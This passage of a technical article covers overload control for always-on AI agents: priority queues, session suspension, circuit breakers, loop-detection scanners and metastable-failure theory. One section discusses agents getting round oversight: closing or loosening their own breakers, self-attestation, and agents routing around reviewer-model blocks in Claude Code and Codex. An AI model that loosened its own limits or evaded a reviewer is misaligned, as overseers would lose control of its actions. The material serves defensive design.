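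The replacement, Cinnamon, sorts requests into six tiers and drops the least important first. It also continuously adjusts its limits based on recent response times and errors. Under overload, the databases handled an average of 5,400 queries a second with Cinnamon, compared with 3,000 with an earlier type of limiter. The slowest 1% of one kind of write took at least 1.0 seconds instead of 3.1. These figures don't isolate the effect of priorities, because Cinnamon also changed how quickly and smoothly the system rejected requests.

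### An order for an agent's queue

The order below is an inference from these server systems, and nobody has tested it on an always-on agent:

| Work | Treatment under overload |
|---|---|
| Safety stops | Act immediately, outside the queue |
| Messages from people | Run before all other queued work, and tell the sender about a long delay |
| Scheduled work that the agent has promised someone | Delay if necessary, and report a missed deadline |
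| Work that the agent proposed to itself | Merge, delay or drop |

A stop command should bypass the queue because it would be useless if it had to wait behind an hour of other work. Work the agent has promised to do should come before work it proposed itself, even if both arrive through the same timer, because someone may be relying on the promised work.

Dropping self-proposed work also directly lowers the gain. At a gain of 0.8, the example agent's backlog grows by 2 wakes an hour. If the software drops a quarter of the self-generated wakes, the effective gain falls to 0.6 and the backlog shrinks by 2 an hour, with no external work lost.

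Priorities and admission limits don't replace the other controls. In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built a proxy that ranks agents' tasks at four levels and, within each level, favours tasks that need fewer resources. They tested parts of it with 11 simulated coding agents sharing a rate-limited service. With only a limit on simultaneous calls, 81.8% of the agents still failed, because each agent stopped at the first rate-limit error or broken connection. Retries inside the proxy made the biggest difference, though the full set of controls worked best.

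### Merging duplicates and expiring stale wakes

Several wakes can often share one run. Claude Code and Hermes Agent, for example, merge missed timer wakes. Merging works for wakes that check the current state of something, such as four missed checks of the same backup. It fails for wakes with separate content, such as emails from three customers, unless the combined run receives all three emails.

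A merged wake should keep the creation time of its oldest member. If each duplicate reset that time, a task that kept recurring would always look new, so it could keep losing its place in the queue and would never expire.

OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes a compromise between merging messages and dropping them. By default, the queue holds up to 20 messages per session. When it is full, the software removes the oldest ones but keeps short summaries, which it gives the model as one follow-up prompt. This reduces the number of model runs, but a summary may omit an important detail. Users' requests take priority over optional events from a group chat, which can't push those requests out of a full queue.

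With expiry times, the software can drop wakes that no longer serve a purpose. A check on traffic before the morning commute is useless by noon, but a promise to pay an invoice still matters. The software could delete the traffic check silently and report the missed payment to the owner, ideally in a single notice with other missed promises. Nous Research's Hermes Agent restarts the timer when a user resumes a paused heartbeat, so it doesn't immediately run a check left over from before the pause.

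Expiry could also prevent the metastable failure in the wake model, where more than ten stale wakes doubled the gain. Wakes that expire before they run can't produce apologies and reminders. But if the software reports every expiry to the agent as a new event, the agent may add to the load by creating a follow-up for each one.

### Neglected maintenance and false urgency

Under strict priority, self-proposed work may never run. Some of that work is useful, and neglecting it can make the overload worse. For instance, untidied memory files can lengthen the context and so lower the agent's capacity.

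OpenClaw limits this starvation by letting foreground work overtake only background work that arrived up to 30 seconds earlier. This protects users very little when the backlog is long, since a new message gains only 30 seconds even if jobs are waiting an hour and a half. OpenClaw also runs heartbeats in a separate lane so that slow background work doesn't block replies.

An agent that can complete 20 runs an hour could reserve two for maintenance and use the other 18 for people's requests and work it has promised to do, which would protect both kinds of work. A person should choose which jobs count as maintenance, because otherwise the agent could label any new project that way.

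The same problem arises if the model sets its own priorities. An agent that reads a list of overdue tasks may call them all urgent, and the priority classes would then have no effect. At Netflix, software at the edge of the system assigns a priority to each request when it arrives. Internal services may lower that priority but never raise it. An agent's scheduler could follow this rule by setting each wake's class from its lineage.

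Letting work inherit the priority of whatever triggered it, as Google does, would be risky for self-generated work. If one email led to a long chain of follow-ups, every follow-up would carry the priority of a human message. A safer rule would let the current run finish at its original priority but put any new wakes it creates in a lower priority class. Some necessary follow-ups would then wait longer than they should. An agent could use a small quota of urgent wakes, perhaps one an hour, for real emergencies such as a nearly full disk.

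Operators can also test the priority labels. Mendiratta and Fedorka describe experiments in which Netflix deliberately fails low-priority requests and checks that users' playback doesn't suffer. An agent's owner could drop a random sample of self-proposed tasks and see whether anyone misses them.

### Sixteen extra sessions

These methods all decide what enters a system or what runs next. Huang and Liu tested a case in which sessions already inside a model server keep it overloaded because their contexts no longer fit in its cache.

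They ran Qwen3-8B with the vLLM serving program on a single AMD MI300X processor. The cache and running requests shared room for 400,000 tokens. Each artificial session made 25 model calls, and its context grew from 6,000 to 37,000 tokens. About 2.1 new sessions arrived each minute, roughly 70% of what the server could handle with a working cache. They ran each workload twice, once unchanged and once with about 16 extra sessions spread over five minutes.

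In 9 of the 12 pairs, only the run with the burst was still degraded when it ended, 70 minutes after the burst. Those nine runs had a cache hit rate of 0.10 to 0.12 and 109 to 159 sessions in the system. The matching runs without a burst had a hit rate of 0.95 and five to nine sessions. In two other pairs both runs degraded, and in one pair neither did.

In 7 of the 11 burst runs that degraded, the hit rate stayed low even after all the extra sessions had finished, so those sessions weren't keeping the failure going. Burst size alone didn't determine whether a run collapsed, since 11 or 13 extra sessions caused a collapse in two runs while 17 did not in another. Two runs degraded without a burst, which suggests that ordinary fluctuations in arrivals can occasionally cause the failure.

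In tests with SGLang, another serving program, the burst run degraded in all four pairs while the matching run stayed healthy, although SGLang had recovered from shorter bursts that sometimes collapsed vLLM. Even without extra load, clearing vLLM's cache, as a restart would, led to a lasting collapse in one of five runs. Adding ordinary computer memory as a second cache only delayed the collapse, and four of six burst runs still ended degraded.

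### Limiting new sessions or suspending old ones

For the recovery tests, Huang and Liu raised arrivals to 2.4 sessions a minute and doubled them for four minutes. Six minutes after the burst ended, they switched on one of several controls. A run counted as recovered once its hit rate reached 0.8 and stayed there. The table covers the runs that had already collapsed when control began:

| Control | Suspends admitted sessions | Recovered | Time to recover |
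|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 of 8 | None recovered |
| Cap on new sessions | No | 2 of 8 | 21–23 minutes |
| Limit that follows response times | Yes | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes |
| Fixed session cap, set from measured cache use | Yes | 7 of 7 | Up to 6 minutes |
| Cache budget | Yes | 7 of 7 | Under 5 minutes |

The totals differ because some workloads had not collapsed under every control. Of the seven that had, the cap on new sessions rescued one and the cache budget rescued all.

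The cap on new sessions did little because the sessions already admitted kept making calls. In the seven matched workloads, these sessions had between 421 and 831 calls left. A collapsed server completed about 0.4 calls a second, so it would have needed roughly 18 to 35 minutes to finish them, even if no new sessions had arrived.

In a separate test, Huang and Liu cut arrivals directly. They calculated from their measurements that a server without a useful cache could finish about 0.8 sessions a minute, a third of the normal arrival rate of 2.4. When they reduced arrivals to 0.6 a minute, the remaining work stayed roughly constant. At 0.36 a minute, with 85% of the usual sessions turned away, the remaining work shrank, but the cache still hadn't recovered when the test ended.

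Suspension works faster because it reduces competition for the cache. A gateway in front of the server pauses a session between two model calls, so it never interrupts a call in progress. The server can then evict that session's context, and the remaining sessions start getting cache hits again. When a suspended session resumes, the server usually has to recompute its context once. As Huang and Liu acknowledge, Peter Denning proposed the same remedy in 1968 for shared computers whose programs no longer all fit in memory.

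### Why the two thresholds differ

The cache budget adds up the contexts of all admitted sessions, plus room for their next replies. It admits a session only if the total would stay within 75% of the cache, and starts suspending sessions when the total exceeds 95%. It resumes suspended sessions before admitting new ones. For a cache of 400,000 tokens, these thresholds are 300,000 and 380,000 tokens.

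Twelve sessions of 25,000 tokens would reach the lower threshold of 300,000. Each call adds about 1,300 tokens to a session, so the total would pass 380,000 after five or six more calls each. The gateway would then suspend whichever session finished a call next, lowering the total to about 350,000. No session could enter until enough others had ended or been suspended to keep the total, including the entering session, below 300,000.

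With a single threshold at 380,000, the gateway would refill the cache to the limit each time a session ended, and the next few calls would push it over again. Sessions would keep moving in and out, and each return would waste processing time. Rebuilding a 21,600-token context took about 2 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds when it was cached. Using two thresholds, a technique called hysteresis, prevents this rapid switching because the gap between them gives admitted sessions room to grow.

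The exact values seem to matter little. With thresholds of 65% and 85%, or 85% and 98%, every run the researchers repeated also recovered within five minutes. All of these settings kept a gap between the two thresholds, so the argument against a single threshold rests on the design, not on a measured comparison.

Counting tokens mattered more when the kind of work changed. One test switched from short sessions to long ones after 30 minutes. Fixed caps of 22 or 34 sessions let the server collapse, while caps of 10 or 14 prevented it but made some of the earlier short sessions wait for minutes. The cache budget avoided both problems. A limit on the number of an agent's runs has the same weakness as a fixed session cap, because it counts a quick check and a long research task equally.

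### What suspension can and cannot fix

Suspending work delays some users to help the rest. Under the cache budget, sessions that arrived in the 20 minutes after control began took a median of 11.6 minutes to finish, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that had never collapsed. Under the cap on new sessions, 317 of 349 sessions hadn't finished by the end of the test.

The cache budget also can't add capacity. In tests with the larger Qwen3-32B, using the lengths and timing of recorded coding sessions, it restored the hit rate in every collapsed run. But at 1.5 sessions a minute the queue kept growing slowly, because even with a working cache the server finished fewer sessions than arrived. Operators would still have had to add machines or refuse work. These tests are weaker evidence of metastability, since at least one run degraded at that load without a burst.

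The main recovery comparison has only seven or eight runs per control, all on one type of processor and a single server. The artificial sessions contained random text, and the recorded ones supplied only lengths and timing, so no agent carried out a task. Clients never retried, and contexts stayed below 40,000 tokens, whereas the median call in the *TraceLab* recordings had 136,000. Suspending a real agent could cause problems that these tests would miss, such as a login expiring or a shopping basket emptying while the agent waits.

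The fixed cap in *Inside the Trap* rescued collapsed servers, so limits on new work can succeed. Success may depend on how tight the cap is, how much work the existing sessions have left and how long the operators can wait. The safer conclusion is that when work already in the system sustains a loop, refusing new work may not end it, or may end it too slowly to help.

The same is true of the wake model at a gain of 1 or more. Suspending self-generated wakes stops them from causing more, but if the gain is still above 1 when they return, the growth resumes. Suspension helps more when the backlog has raised the gain. With 30 wakes waiting, the example agent could lower its gain from 0.8 to 0.4 by setting 20 aside, then bring them back as space appeared. It would clear the whole backlog in about five hours without losing any work, provided the delays didn't create extra work, such as writing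 an apology for each late wake.

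## Circuit breakers for agents

Suspension helps when a system has too much work. If a service is down, or an agent's work has become pointless, it may be better to stop one kind of activity completely for a while. A circuit breaker is a software switch that stops calls after repeated failure, waits, and then tests whether to resume them.

### Closed, open and half-open

According to Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014), Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*, announced as new in May 2007 (Toolshed Technologies, 2007), popularized the circuit breaker pattern. Whether Nygard invented the pattern is less certain. In *Failure Comes in Flavors*, he argues for it on the grounds that faults cluster. A problem with a remote service often lasts for minutes or hours, so an immediate retry will probably fail too.

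The breaker sits between a program and the service it calls. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" is the normal state:

| State | What happens to a call | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes to the service, and the breaker records whether it failed | The breaker opens when recent failures reach a threshold |
| Open | It fails at once, without reaching the service | The breaker becomes half-open when a waiting time ends |
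| Half-open | Only one or a few test requests reach the service | Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it and restarts the wait |

The breaker counts failures only within a recent window, so occasional errors don't add up over days. It may also need a minimum number of calls before it can open. By default, the breaker in Microsoft's .NET software opens when 10% of at least 100 calls fail within 30 seconds, and it stays open for five seconds (Microsoft, 2025). An agent that makes 20 calls every half hour would never reach that minimum. Its breaker should count failures among the last 10 or 20 calls, however old, and keep the count between runs.

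### HiveMind

Agyemang and colleagues built a circuit breaker into HiveMind, their proxy for agents that share a model provider. They added it because of an incident on 15 April 2026, when they started 11 Claude Code agents at once on a single account. Three failed because of dropped connections or a server error, wasting about 135,000 tokens.

HiveMind adjusts how many requests it allows at once. It raises the limit by 0.5 at each update if the average response time is within a target, and halves it if responses are too slow or a request fails. One error therefore cuts a limit of eight to four, and recovering takes eight good updates. Internet connections use the same rule to avoid congestion.

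The breaker opens when half of the last 20 requests have failed. The proxy then rejects every request for ten seconds and sends the agents a retry time. After that, it lets one real request through as a test.

The main evaluation used a simulated provider and simulated agents. Each agent made a series of calls and gave up at the first error it could not recover from:

| Scenario | Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Injected errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with HiveMind |
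|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| Medium group | 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| Large group | 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| Very large group | 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| Replay of the incident | 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| Stress test | 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| Sudden slow responses | 10 | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

HiveMind took longer overall because it made requests wait, but far more agents finished. The baseline is weak, though, because it didn't include agents that retry on their own. Agyemang and colleagues argue that such agents would all retry together and hit the rate limit again. Many client libraries retry by default, so ordinary agents might do better than the simulated ones.

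The results also vary between runs. In the replay, two of the 11 agents failed with the full system, but none did when the researchers ran the same scenario to compare HiveMind's parts. One agent failed when they removed the adjustable limit, which is within the variation between runs. The researchers attribute the remaining failures in the replay and the stress test to injected errors, but 10% of agents also failed in two scenarios without injected errors.

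The tests also don't show whether the breaker helped, because the researchers never switched off the breaker alone. At an error rate of 13%, the chance that at least ten of 20 requests fail is below 1 in 10,000, so the breaker could realistically have opened in the replay only if the provider was also refusing many requests for exceeding the rate limit.

In tests with two real model servers on a local machine, HiveMind's proxy added less than 3 milliseconds per request. No agents failed in the reported runs, with or without HiveMind, so those tests can't show whether it protects agents from failure. The study provides good evidence for handling retries in one shared place but almost none about circuit breakers.

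### When every call succeeds

A more basic problem with using an ordinary breaker on a runaway agent is that nothing may be failing. According to the documentation for *tool-loop-guard*, a small programming library, neither a breaker nor a time limit on each call will catch an agent that repeats the same successful call. In the repeated-welcome incident of May 2026, the agents replied normally throughout 5,080 requests, so a breaker that counted errors would probably not have tripped all night.

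A breaker for agents therefore needs other conditions for opening, and each can stop legitimate work. The most direct condition is spending. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes a breaker that stops further calls once a session's total cost passes a limit. Its loosest setting, $0.50, would have stopped more than half of the coding sessions in the *TraceLab* recordings, where the median cost was $0.61.

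The same paper has a second rule that looks for sudden growth in the prompt. If Δp is the increase in input tokens since the previous turn and p₁ is the size of the first prompt, the breaker opens when

Δp > τ_abs, or when both Δp/p₁ > θ and Δp > τ_min.

The first part uses the threshold τ_abs to catch any very large jump in prompt size. The second part catches a jump that is large compared with the first prompt, and τ_min stops it from reacting to small growth in a tiny prompt. Opening one long document could set off either part. A loop that starts a fresh session each time could escape both, because its prompts never grow. Comparing the agent's total spending in the last hour with a normal hour would catch that loop, but it would also stop the agent on an unusually busy day.

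A breaker can instead compare self-generated wakes with external ones. In the wake model, the example agent normally has 4 self-generated wakes and 6 external ones an hour. After the burst, it has 16 self-generated wakes and still 6 external ones. A limit of two self-generated wakes per external wake would separate these cases. But a user who asks the agent to check a build every five minutes would cause 12 wakes an hour with a single message, so the scheduler would have to exempt timers that a person has approved. The ratio's accuracy also depends on the accuracy of the lineage records.

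OpenClaw has a feature that detects repeated tool calls. According to *Tool-loop detection*, it is off by default because leading models rarely need it. The feature keeps the last 30 tool calls, warns after 10 repeats and blocks the pattern after 20 if the results are also identical. It can also catch an agent that alternates between two calls. Waiting for a slow download can look like a loop, so OpenClaw advises users who get false alarms to raise the thresholds or switch off the detector responsible.

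OpenClaw normally keeps these counts within one run so that a heartbeat doesn't start with old ones. An agent could therefore make the same useless call nine times in each of 48 daily heartbeats, or 432 times a day, without a warning. A narrower guard, on by default, aborts a run if the agent makes the same call with the same result three times just after the software has condensed an overlong conversation.

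An instruction to the model may be enough to end a simple repetition. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetics software, responds to repeated calls by telling the model to summarize its work. This ended 12 of 14 loops, and the other two continued until they reached a fixed cap on calls. It makes sense to try such an instruction first and open the breaker only if the repetition continues.

The last condition is a lack of progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing the last three outputs or file states, or checking whether a measure such as the share of passing tests has stopped improving. If there is no progress, the software saves the agent's state and hands control to a person or a supervising program. This check would interrupt an agent that is reading a lot before it writes anything. It could also miss a loop that makes trivial changes, such as the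 program Ash left running, which wrote the time into a file.

### An outage, a heartbeat and a released backlog

Suppose the example agent answers 6 emails an hour, one every ten minutes, and needs a customer database for each. Its breaker opens when five of the last ten database calls have failed, waits ten minutes and sends one test lookup. All the numbers are invented:

| Time | State | What happens |
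|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Closed | The database stops answering |
| 9:05 | Closed | An email starts a run, and its five database calls fail |
| 9:06 | Open | The scheduler sets that email aside and holds new ones |
| 9:16 | Half-open, then open | The first test fails, and the wait starts again |
| 9:30 | Open | A heartbeat comes due |
| 10:50 | Open | The database recovers, but the breaker stays open until the next test |
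| 10:56 | Half-open, then closed | The eleventh test succeeds, with 12 emails waiting |

The breaker blocks database calls but not timers, so the 9:30 heartbeat would still wake the agent, which would fail at once and perhaps write itself a reminder to investigate. The next two heartbeats could add more reminders. A safer scheduler would check the breaker first, then either skip the heartbeat or give the model only the tasks that don't need the database. Ordinary code should send the test lookup, because a model that reads a failed result might create follow-up work.

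New work must not restart the waiting time either. If each held email reset the ten-minute wait, emails arriving every ten minutes would postpone the test forever. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* warns about a similar problem in programs that make several calls at once, and recommends that the first failure determine when the wait ends.

The riskiest moment comes at 10:56. One successful lookup shows that the database can answer one call, but the database or the agent may still be unable to handle everything that has been waiting. If the scheduler releases all 12 emails together, it recreates the burst of 12 from the wake model, and the backlog would keep growing even with the database working normally.

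The scheduler could instead release eight emails, few enough to stay below that model's threshold, and add the others as the queue shortens. All 12 would then be gone in two hours. This works only if the emails still on hold don't prompt apologies or reminders. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) likewise restores traffic to a recovered tool over several successful calls. HiveMind lowers its limit on simultaneous requests as errors build up, so fewer get through just after the breaker closes.

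### From one tool to a whole fleet

A breaker on one tool leaves the rest of the agent working, but it cannot stop a loop that uses other tools. A breaker on one lineage stops only the work that followed from a particular event, as long as the lineage records are intact. A breaker on the whole agent doesn't need those records, but it may also block the owner's messages.

Agents with separate circuit breakers can keep triggering each other without tripping any of them. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) analyses a related problem in workflows where a failed step can send work back to an earlier one. If each step has its own allowance for such repairs, two steps can restore each other's allowances indefinitely, so the paper's proof that a workflow ends requires one shared allowance. Two agents that respond to each other may similarly need a breaker on their combined activity.

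Some designs for groups of agents restrict individual agents before halting wider activity. *AgentCity* (2026) freezes an agent that makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one part of a task. If more than three freezes occur within 20 minutes, the whole mission stops and people review it. A large fleet doing ordinary coding might trigger this stop with nothing wrong, because one request in a hundred in the *TraceLab* recordings led to at least 86 further model calls. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes intermediate steps, such as limiting the request rate of unusually active agents, before pausing all non-essential activity.

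A breaker that covers more than the faulty part of a system can do more damage than the fault. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) gives the example of a database that divides its records by name across three machines. A convention for people called Aaron overloads the machine for A to H, while the other two work normally. If the breaker opens, Jane and Tracy lose a service that was working for them, but it gives no protection if it stays closed. Brooker objects that modern systems can fail in part and still serve most users, and a breaker turns that partial failure into a complete one.

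The usual suggestion is to give each part its own breaker, and Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* warns against combining errors from separate parts of a data store. Brooker doubts this solves the problem, because the caller would need information about how the service divides its data, which it usually doesn't have and shouldn't have.

Narrow breakers also have less data to act on. Brooker simulated 100 clients in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022) and found that breakers started to open at about half the intended failure rate, because each breaker used only its own client's few calls. Spreading the same traffic over more clients made this worse. A breaker for each lineage would have the same problem, since many lineages contain only one or two runs.

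The breakers in that simulation blocked retries but not first attempts, so opening one too early did limited harm. An agent's breaker could likewise block self-generated wakes and let external ones through. This seems the best default for a runaway agent, because a false alarm would delay the agent's own projects without cutting off its owner. This kind of breaker fails if external messages are part of the loop, as when another agent keeps replying.

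### Who may close the breaker

Software can safely close a breaker that opened because a database was down, since the test checks whether the database is working again. But when the agent's own behaviour opened the breaker, waiting ten minutes doesn't change the agent's instructions or task list, so the agent may pass the test with one harmless run and then resume the loop. Before the breaker is closed, a person should look at what the agent was doing, or a program that the agent can't alter should check that the cause is gone. Fowler, AWS and Microsoft all recommend that operators be able to open or close a breaker by hand, which also lets them stop an agent before any threshold is reached.

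The agent should not be able to close its own breaker. An agent trying to finish a task may treat an open breaker as an obstacle, and any reasoning error that started the loop could also lead it to conclude that the loop is over. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the term "self-attestation" for a check that relies on a value supplied by the thing it is checking, and they found three such checks in their own software. A breaker that closes when the agent reports that it has recovered would also be self-attestation.

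The breaker's settings and counts need the same protection. HiveMind offers its controls as tools that agents can call, including one that changes the rules for simultaneous requests while the proxy is running. An agent with that tool could loosen its own limits. Letting an agent open its breaker is much less risky, because the worst result is usually a delay.

If a person must reset the breaker, an agent that trips it at night may stay stopped until morning, which is another reason to keep external work running. Owners should trip the breaker deliberately from time to time to check that it works. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six written limits in their own project that no code enforced.

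### Breakers in current products

Some coding agents have circuit breakers that count blocked actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews many of the agent's actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The agent can't switch modes in response to a chat request, and the reviewing model treats any attempt by the agent to send keystrokes to Claude Code's interface as the agent changing its own oversight.

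The pause depends on someone being there. When Claude Code can't ask for approval, as may happen in a scheduled job, it still blocks the action after three refusals but doesn't stop the run. An unattended agent can therefore keep trying alternatives until it reaches some other limit.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a "rejection circuit breaker" for its coding agent, Codex. The breaker ends the current turn after a reviewing model refuses three actions in a row or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. The user can then approve one specific action for a single retry, which the reviewing model checks again. OpenAI reports that in internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals, so stopping at the first one would waste useful work. The breaker ends the turn after repeated refusals partly to make it harder for Codex to find a way around the reviewer.

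These breakers catch an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but a loop of permitted actions never trips them. Codex also counts refusals separately in each turn, so the count restarts at zero when the agent wakes again. OpenClaw, however, limits consecutive failed runs of a recurring job and keeps that count from one wake to the next.

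## Finding unbounded loops before deployment

A circuit breaker can only stop a loop that has already started, but developers can also look for problems before deployment. A loop with no effective limit is a bug. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such bugs from metastable failures, which can occur in code with no explicit bug. Developers therefore need to check whether any resource-intensive loop lacks an effective limit, and also whether parts that work well alone could keep disturbing one another.

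### Searching code for missing limits

In July 2026, *When Agents Do Not Stop* presented IAL-Scan, a program that looks for infinite agentic loops in Python projects without running them. It works in five steps:

1. It reads the code and lists the model calls, tool calls, changes to stored state, limits, and conditions that decide whether a loop continues.
2. It connects these in a graph that shows which step can lead to which.
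3. It finds cycles in the graph and keeps those that the agent can reach and that repeat a costly action or keep adding to stored text.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reviews the remaining cases and discards likely false alarms.

The second step is difficult because many loops don't look like loops in the developer's code. A developer may register a tool in one file, and the framework calls it from somewhere else. IAL-Scan therefore models how eight common frameworks behave.

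The fourth step detects misplaced limits. Suppose one agent writes a report and another keeps sending it back for improvement. A cap of ten turns on the writer doesn't limit how often the reviewer restarts it. IAL-Scan also doesn't count an exit as a limit if the model's output determines whether the loop ends.

One confirmed unbounded loop is in virtual assistant code published by the chip maker NVIDIA. The loop calls a model with no cap on attempts or time, and ends when the reply contains text or a tool call. If the reply is empty, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and tries again. If the model kept returning empty replies, the loop would continue, and each attempt would send a longer conversation. Because a single usable reply ends the loop, it would be metastable only if the growing conversation was itself causing the empty replies.

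### What the survey found

IAL-Scan reported 74 cases in 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, and reviewers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms. They had limits, but IAL-Scan missed them because of where they were set, such as in a framework's default of three iterations.

| Pattern | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a cap | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a cap | 16 | 11 |
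| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Restarts, delegation or evaluation that send work back | 5 | 4 |

The reviewers judged that 65 of the loops could run up large bills and 19 could fill the context window. They confirmed the cases by reading code, so the survey counts missing limits rather than agents that ran away.

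The researchers compared IAL-Scan with two simpler methods on 264 projects, the ones in which its first four steps had found at least one suspicious cycle. One was OpenAI's Codex, which could examine a whole project. The other gave GPT-5.5 one file at a time:

| Method | Cases reported | Found, out of the 68 confirmed | Average tokens per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 | 4,200 |
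| Codex | 140 | 50 | 141,900 |
| GPT-5.5, file by file | 183 | 23 | 18,100 |

This comparison favours IAL-Scan, because the 68 loops are the ones it found. The other methods also had only three minutes per project. Codex ran out of time or failed in 75 projects, and the file-by-file method read only 37% of the Python files.

Reviewers checked what the two other methods had reported and confirmed seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, so IAL-Scan found 68 of at least 75 loops in these 264 projects. Nobody knows how many it missed in the other 6,285 projects, so at least 47 projects, or 0.7% of the total, are affected.

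The final review by a language model is the least reliable step. In three repeated runs, the first four steps always produced the same 340 candidates, but the review kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, it kept 41. A developer checking one project could skip this step and read the candidates by hand, since there were only 1.3 per project on average and about one in five was a real loop.

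IAL-Scan excludes by design loops that have a limit but make no useful progress, because code alone can't show whether an agent's work is useful. It would probably not have flagged the contest agent that kept checking for replies. It also has limited support for custom schedulers, so it could miss a cycle in which one run saves a reminder and a later wake acts on it, the kind of loop that matters most for always-on agents.

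### Limits that cover a single run

A proof of termination can have the same gap. Liu (2026) proves in *$\lambda_A$* that an agent with a cap of n steps stops after at most n steps, provided that every model call and tool call finishes. A run therefore costs at most n times as much as its most expensive call. With 20 steps at one cent each, the maximum is 20 cents. But like any turn cap, the proof doesn't limit the number of wakes.

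Liu also built a checker that looks for mistakes in agents' configuration files, such as a missing tool for ending the work. It classed 94.1% of 835 configurations from GitHub as incomplete, but that figure overstates the danger because many projects put part of the agent's behaviour in Python code. Liu estimates that only 54% of the warnings were correct when the checker read configuration files alone. When it also read the code, between 96% and 100% were correct. An owner who wants to know whether an agent will stop therefore needs to check both.

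### A precursor in databases

Database researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Many databases can run rules automatically when data changes, and one rule's change may set off another rule. Database engineers call these rules triggers, but they don't mean the kind of trigger that starts a metastable failure. *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* (Lee and Ling, 1999) gives an example with two rules. One raises an employee's salary whenever their allowance rises, and the other raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whenever their salary rises. A single pay rise in that department would start an endless series of increases.

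The standard test draws an arrow from one rule to another if the first could activate the second. If the arrows form no cycle, the rules always stop. In 1994, Baralis and Widom made the test more precise in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* by examining what each rule does to the data. One of their rules sets the interest rate to zero for accounts with a low balance. Another raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. A simpler test would flag a possible loop because both rules change the interest rate. But a rate of zero never satisfies the second rule's condition, so there is no arrow from the first rule to the second and no cycle.

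A cycle doesn't always mean an endless loop. Lee and Ling describe a rule that can activate itself at most three times, because each round replaces part of the data with zeros until the rule's condition fails. They developed a way to recognise some of these finite cycles, but no method can decide every case.

Agents are harder to analyse than database rules because a model's decisions don't follow a written condition, so an analyst usually has to assume that the model might continue every time. The same kind of graph is still useful for wakes. An owner could list the kinds of run an agent has, such as email replies, scheduled checks and command results, and draw an arrow wherever one kind can cause another. Every cycle in the graph then needs a limit that the software enforces.

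### Sound parts that disturb one another

A system with a limit on every loop can still have a metastable failure, because capped retries can overload a server. Farahbakhsh and colleagues, who trace such failures to metastable faults, defined the idea exactly in June 2026.

Their theory measures each part's distance from health with a potential function, which gives every state of the part a number that is zero when the part is healthy and positive otherwise. The part's own actions must never raise this number, so only its surroundings can. If the surroundings behave well for long enough, the number falls to zero and stays there.

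One part's action is destabilising if it can raise another part's potential from zero, or can fail to lower a potential that is already positive. A metastable fault is a cycle of parts in which each part has a destabilising action that affects the next. A metastable failure occurs when some part's potential never falls to zero, or keeps rising above it again, even though outside conditions are good.

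Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that such a failure requires a fault. Without a cycle of destabilising actions, at least one part receives only helpful actions and recovers. It then provides good conditions for the parts that depend on it, which recover in turn until the whole system is healthy.

The reverse doesn't hold, because the same parts also stabilise one another. Whether a fault leads to failure depends on scheduling, which here means everything that determines the order of events, including queues and timers. If destabilising actions keep happening before stabilising ones can take effect, the system never recovers.

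### The retry example

In their main example, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. A client program resends any request that has gone unanswered for four steps, and it never gives up. The server's potential is the part of its queue that it can't handle in one step:

f₁ = max(0, Q − 35),

where Q is the length of the queue. The client's potential depends on P, the number of unanswered requests:

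f₂ = max(0, P − 20).

The cutoff of 20 is the spare capacity of 5 requests per step times the timeout of 4 steps. If P requests are unanswered, the client resends about P/4 of them each step. Once P exceeds 20, the retries exceed the spare capacity.

Suppose a burst leaves 200 requests unanswered. The client then sends about 50 retries and 30 new requests per step, but the server can handle only 35 of these 80, so its queue grows by 45 per step. Much of the server's work also goes to retries of requests it has already answered, which doesn't shorten the client's list of unanswered requests. The retries lengthen the queue, and the longer queue delays the answers the client is waiting for.

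The server can recover by keeping retries in a separate queue and handling original requests first. It then answers 35 originals per step while only 30 arrive, so it clears the backlog of 200 unanswered requests in 40 steps. About 1,000 useless retries would remain in the second queue, but they would no longer delay original requests. The fault remains because the client can still send retries, but it no longer leads to failure.

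Farahbakhsh and colleagues also recommend exponential backoff, but a cap on the wait weakens this remedy. If the wait in this example could grow only to 40 steps, the cutoff would rise from 20 unanswered requests to 200, and a burst above that could still cause a lasting failure.

### Failures that look different from overload

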